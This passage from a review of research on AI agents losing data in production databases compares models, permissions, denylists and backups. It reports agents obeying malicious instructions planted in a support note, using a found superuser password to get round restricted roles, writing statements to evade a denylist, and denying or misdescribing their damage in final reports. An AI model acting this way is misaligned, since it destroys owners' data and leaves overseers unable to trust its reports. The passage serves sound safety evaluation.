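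The agents could run statements, list the tables and write a final report. Four of the twelve core tasks are ordinary, such as marking one order as shipped. The other eight contain a hazard that the prompt doesn't mention. In one, the agent is told that the disk is nearly full and is asked to free some space. In another, it is asked to tidy production by keeping five named tables and removing everything else. Each database had 432 trials for each set of permissions, covering the twelve tasks in three wordings, with four main models and three random seeds.

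The default permissions came from the vendor's quickstart guide, which often makes the agent a superuser. The least-privilege permissions followed the vendor's advice where there was any. SQLite has no user accounts, so it ran only with the defaults.

### Scripted mistakes on four databases

Without backups, the four relational databases offered little protection. Mistakes caused permanent loss in 17 of 21 cases on PostgreSQL, 18 of 21 on both MySQL and MariaDB, and 15 of 17 on SQLite.

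Only one mistake had different results on different databases. The script opened a transaction, dropped the orders table and rolled back. PostgreSQL and SQLite restored the table, but MySQL and MariaDB did not, because they commit automatically before dropping a table. All four could roll back an ordinary row deletion. A tool that tests changes by running them in a transaction and rolling back can therefore test a `DELETE` on any of them, but testing a `DROP TABLE` on MySQL or MariaDB would delete the table.

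Every loss of protected rows was reversible with the minimum backup that each vendor documents. The researchers made each backup just before the mistake, with no legitimate work in between, so the result confirms that the vendors' instructions work but doesn't measure how much recent data a company would lose. One scripted mistake also created a new superuser, and on MySQL and MariaDB that account survived the restore. Anyone recovering those databases after an incident should check the list of users as well as the data.

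The researchers also compared least privilege with a denylist, the guard mentioned earlier that looks for dangerous patterns in a statement. The table shows how many cases of permanent loss each one prevented on PostgreSQL, MySQL and MariaDB:

| Scripted mistake | Cases | Least privilege | Denylist | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping a table or other object | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Mass deletion | 12 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
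| Mass update | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Changing a table's structure | 9 | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| Dropping a table with a found credential | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Wiping everything | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Dropping a table in a transaction, then rolling back | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Staging cleanup run in production | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Statement written to evade the denylist | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Most of these results follow from how the two defenses work. The least-privilege role can't create, alter or drop tables, but it can update and delete rows. The denylist rejects any `UPDATE` without a `WHERE` clause, which includes the scripted mass updates.

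The result for agents that find credentials would probably hold elsewhere, because restricting an agent's identity does nothing once the agent logs in as someone else, while a filter on statements applies to every identity. Even with both defenses in place, half of the mass deletions still went through.

### What agents destroyed with default settings

The next table shows the share of trials that ended in permanent loss. The last two columns leave out a spare copy of the orders table and count only original rows:

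| Database | Any protected row, default | Any protected row, least privilege | Original rows, default | Original rows, least privilege |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassandra | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| ClickHouse | 3.9% | 3.7% | 3.9% | 3.5% |
| MongoDB | 6.9% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| OpenSearch | 10.9% | 3.7% | 3.2% | 3.0% |
| Kafka | 11.3% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 0.0% |
| Valkey | 13.2% | 0.2% | 11.1% | 0.0% |
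| PostgreSQL | 13.7% | 5.1% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| MySQL | 15.3% | 6.9% | 7.2% | 6.7% |
| SQLite | 15.5% | n/a | 6.3% | n/a |

The agents destroyed protected rows in 62 of the 432 default trials on Cassandra, about as often as on MySQL. But Cassandra takes a snapshot before it empties or drops a table, and the drill restored the data every time. Across both sets of permissions, only one of the 83 losses on Cassandra was permanent. An `UPDATE` caused it, and Cassandra takes no snapshot before an update.

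ClickHouse keeps a dropped table for 480 seconds by default. The recovery drill ran within seconds of the mistake and cut the number of ClickHouse trials that ended in a loss from 68 to 17. If a person had noticed the mistake only after ten minutes, the table would have been gone.

MySQL might recover more data in practice than it did in these trials. It logs changes by default, and lost data can sometimes be rebuilt if the log still holds the server's whole history. The researchers loaded the shop's data with logging turned off and cleared the log before each trial, so there was nothing to rebuild from.

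Of the 3,887 default trials, 392 ended in permanent loss, but 215 of those lost only the spare copy of the orders table, which sat in production beside the original. In 154 of the 215, the agent had followed an instruction to keep five named tables, and the copy wasn't one of them. In the other 61, it dropped the copy to free disk space. A company that relies on such a copy would still want to keep it, but deleting it loses no orders. If only original rows are counted, the rate of permanent loss falls from 10.1% to 4.6%.

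### Whether the model or the database matters more

With default permissions, permanent loss ranged from 3.0% for Granite-4.1-8B to 16.8% for Gemma-4-12B. That 13.8-point spread is nearly as wide as the 15.5 points between Cassandra and SQLite. The database spread is 1.13 times the model spread, with a 95% interval from 0.96 to 2.39, so it is unclear from this study whether the choice of model or database matters more.

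In the registered test, the spread in attempted damage between databases was 4.1 times as wide as the spread between models. This figure is misleading because the measure counted deletions that the user had asked for and missed some harmful updates on Valkey and OpenSearch. With those updates included, the ratio falls to 2.9, and in the hazard tasks alone to 1.9, with an interval that includes 1. Nine databases will also usually show a wider spread than four models even if databases and models matter equally, and in simulations of that case the typical ratio was about 1.5.

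These models also struggled to use some databases, completing only 8% to 26% of the ordinary tasks on Kafka, MongoDB and Valkey with default permissions. They still caused permanent loss in 17% of the hazard tasks on Kafka and 19% on Valkey, compared with 20% on PostgreSQL. Valkey's `FLUSHDB` command empties a database without needing a filter, so an agent can delete every customer record even if it can't look up a particular customer.

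A more capable model from the same family didn't cause permanent loss less often. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B completed 83% of the ordinary MongoDB tasks, while the smaller Qwen models completed at most 17%. Across all nine databases, it caused permanent loss in 12.7% of trials, compared with 10.8% and 12.0% for the smaller two. This comparison used one random seed, so the differences in loss rates mean little.

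The models did well on one task, in which the user mentions a code freeze, tells the agent not to change anything, and asks only for the number of canceled orders. No agent changed anything in any of the 612 trials. The agent at SaaStr had also been told not to make changes, but its job was to build an app, which gave it far more reason to write to the database than a request for a count would.

### Why least privilege helped only on some databases

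Least privilege prevented the loss of original rows where it withheld the operation responsible. On Valkey, nearly all of these losses came from commands that empty a whole database. The restricted role couldn't run those commands, and the number of trials that lost original rows fell from 48 to 0. On Kafka, it fell from 14 to 0. Twelve of those 14 trials involved deleting records or whole topics. Kafka requires the same permission for both, and the restricted role didn't have it.

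Least privilege left the number of losses at 21 on PostgreSQL and reduced it only from 31 to 29 on MySQL, where agents, as on PostgreSQL, still had permission to delete rows. The malicious support note about canceled orders accounted for about half of the losses under default permissions on PostgreSQL and a third of those on MySQL. Some agents turned to `DELETE` after the database rejected a `TRUNCATE` or `DROP TABLE`. Least privilege mainly kept agents from dropping the spare copy of the orders table.

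MongoDB's restricted role has the same gap. It can't drop a collection, but it can still empty one by deleting without a filter. The researchers didn't test row-level security or stored procedures that count rows, either of which could limit the deletions themselves.

The restrictions had little effect on ordinary work. Success on the four ordinary tasks fell most on Cassandra, by nine percentage points, and changed by less than one point on PostgreSQL and MySQL. On Kafka, MongoDB and Valkey, the models failed so often with default permissions that the test couldn't have detected a drop. Least privilege also blocks changes to a table's structure even when the user has asked for them, but none of the ordinary tasks involved such a change.

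Those blocked requests led some agents to log in with another account. The researchers had left a superuser's name and password in an application table. The password appeared in the output of 106 of the main models' 4,032 restricted trials, and in 24 of those the agent logged in with it. In 18 of the 24, the agent did so to make a table change that the user had requested. Two of the other six ended in permanent loss, and in one of these the agent dropped a whole MongoDB database.

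Qwen3.5-9B saw the password in 70 trials and used it in 20 of them. In a separate task that the restricted role couldn't complete, agents guessed usernames such as "admin" or "root" in 127 of 288 trials, and the databases refused every attempt.

In a follow-up with 2,916 trials, MariaDB, Redis and Elasticsearch each behaved much like their closest relative among the original nine. The Elasticsearch trials also showed that a refusal can sometimes make an agent more precise. By default, Elasticsearch refuses to delete its indices (its equivalent of tables) by wildcard, a pattern such as `staging-*`. With default permissions, it refused such deletions in 13 trials. In 12 of them, the agent then deleted or emptied the same staging indices by name, which at least replaced the filter with a list that someone could read.

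### What the agents reported afterwards

The four main models did damage in 739 trials. In 123 of those, the agent left no report, nearly always because it had run out of turns. In at least 26 others, the agent omitted or denied the change in its report. Together, these 149 trials (20.2%) lacked a usable account. The true share could be higher, because the researchers reread only the reports their software had flagged.

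Several reports on Valkey state that the agent emptied database 1, which held staging, but it had emptied database 0, which held production. One reads "Production database (database 0) was not affected". Someone who relied on that report would have no reason to start a restore, and on a database like ClickHouse the time limit for an undo could pass in the meantime. A company needs to compare the data before and after the agent's work instead of relying on the report.

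### How much weight the study can bear

The 432 trials per database cover only about a dozen independent tasks, because the three wordings of each task gave almost the same results, and all three random seeds agreed on whether there was permanent loss 94% to 96% of the time. Allowing for the repetition across seeds and models, the 95% interval for MySQL's loss rate runs from 7% to 25%, compared with 12% to 19% if the trials were independent. At the level of whole tasks, the reduction in original-row loss from least privilege isn't statistically significant on any database.

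For Valkey, this hardly weakens the conclusion. An agent whose role excludes `FLUSHDB` can't run it, and the test only confirms that nearly all the losses came from such commands. The exact percentages are less reliable because they depend on the choice of tasks and layouts. On Valkey, keeping production data in database 0 accounted for 23 of the 57 default losses, and without them the rate would be about 8%. Another 15 came from `FLUSHALL`, which would have emptied production in any layout.

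Several of the most informative measures were also added late. The researchers started counting original rows separately only after seeing the main results, and this measure leaves out the table that least privilege mostly protected. They also added the recovery drill for Cassandra and ClickHouse afterwards, because the step planned for the original trials did nothing. For the drill, they replayed the agents' statements, and the replay matched the recorded damage in 193 of 194 trials, so the results are probably sound.

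The authors build LibreDB Studio, a database tool, and used an AI coding assistant to write much of the software and the text. Their tool's MCP server relies on the database's own read-only mode, so they had some interest in showing that permissions work better than a denylist. They disclosed this in advance and published all the records. Their denylist did better than permissions in three of the nine classes of mistake.

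The biggest limitation is the small size of the models. Five of the six have between 4 and 12 billion parameters, and the sixth uses about 3 billion of its 35 billion at a time. The researchers ran all six on one laptop.

### What tests of larger models add

*SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of larger models. It tested 13 models on 716 tasks in simulated software projects. Some projects contain malicious instructions, some offer a dangerous shortcut, and others contain a warning that the agent has to find. The main measure is the share of runs with a harmful action, excluding runs where the model made no progress or refused without good reason. Claude Opus 4.6, the model in the PocketOS incident, had the lowest share at 54.7%, followed by GPT-5.4 at 63.9%.

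Opus 4.6 lost its lead on tasks about destroying data. It took a harmful action in 78% to 83% of runs, depending on the kind of trap, compared with 50% to 62% for GPT-5.4. Neither model did well, and the difference between them is uncertain because each figure rests on roughly 25 runs.

One task closely resembles a bulk deletion with a bad selector. The user asks the agent to clear one project's old files from a shared cache. One tool moves only that project's files to quarantine, but using it safely requires reading several notes first. A faster tool needs only the project's name, but deletes every project's cached files. Most models chose the faster tool, while Opus 4.6 used the safe one. If the developers had limited the faster tool to the named project, either choice would have left the other projects' files intact.

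These rates are much higher than the ones Kaya and colleagues reported, mainly because the two studies count different things. Every task in the larger test contains a trap, and one unsafe command or piece of advice counts as harm even if someone could undo it. Also, in 30% of the harmful runs, fixed rules found no harm and only a model judge flagged it.

Hu and colleagues likewise found only a small benefit from model size. Within the Qwen3.5 family, the harmful share was 78.6% for the 9-billion-parameter model and 73.4% for the 397-billion-parameter one. The choice of harness also made little difference, with averages between 67.8% and 70.5% across the three tested. The Overeager study found a large gap between four complete coding products, but these three harnesses are much simpler than those products.

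*DBA-Bench* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can repair a running PostgreSQL database safely. Eight automated systems, two of them database agents built on GPT-5.5, each tried to fix 106 faults. They fixed the problem in 19.6% of runs and passed the full safety standard in 12.4%. If every safe pass was also a fix, more than a third of the fixes fell short of that standard. The best system passed in 17.9% of scenarios, while the human database administrator passed in 93.4%. This wide gap matters to anyone planning to give an agent access to a production database in an emergency, although the results don't include a rate of data loss.

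Other database benchmarks measure ability more than damage. *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (2026) tests only reads. The best agent answered 57% of the questions correctly on the first try, and in 90% of the failures, the agent picked the right data but got the plan or the implementation wrong. In a deletion, the same kind of mistake would produce a filter that matches the wrong rows. *DiagDBench* (2026) is more current and gives GPT-6 Astra and other models an administrator's credentials and up to 20 actions to diagnose and repair a database.

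Current frontier models would probably do better than the small ones on at least one hazard, malicious instructions hidden in data. On the four SQL databases where the small models often read the malicious support note, they obeyed it in 35% to 48% of the trials in which they saw it. In Anthropic's own test of hidden instructions, a single attack on Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time. The tests differ, but a model that resistant would avoid many of the losses of original rows on PostgreSQL and MySQL, though recovering from the rest would still require a backup.

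### What each view can claim

Under the same permissions, Gemma lost data more than five times as often as Granite, which gives some support to people who rely on the model's judgment. But some of Granite's advantage may have come from failing to complete tasks. On MySQL it lost data in 7% of the hazard tasks, compared with 28% for the other three models, but it also completed only 68% of the ordinary tasks, while each of the others completed 97%. Buyers should therefore compare models on task completion as well as data loss.

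These studies support limits inside the tool only indirectly, because none of them tested a preflight count, a maximum or a two-step delete. The denylist was the closest safeguard they tested, and it let half of the mass deletions through. A maximum might have caught more of them, since it depends on the number of matching rows instead of the wording of the statement. The cache task supports the narrower claim that a badly scoped tool can cause widespread damage even when the request is harmless.

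Supporters of strict permissions have good evidence for withholding commands that empty or drop whole collections. That evidence doesn't cover agents that must delete rows to do their work, and withholding the commands only works if the agent can't reach other credentials that allow them.

The database trials didn't include approval, so they can't show whether a person would have caught the mistakes. They do support the earlier point that an approver shouldn't rely on the agent's description, since an agent that believes it emptied staging would probably have told an approver beforehand that it was going to empty staging.

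Recovery has the best results. It reversed every scripted loss, and a default snapshot saved nearly everything on Cassandra. But the drill began within seconds, and nobody had to notice the mistake first. Kaya and colleagues also planned to measure how often protected rows leaked into the agents' output but never built that measure, so the study has no results on the damage from bulk reads, which backups can't undo.
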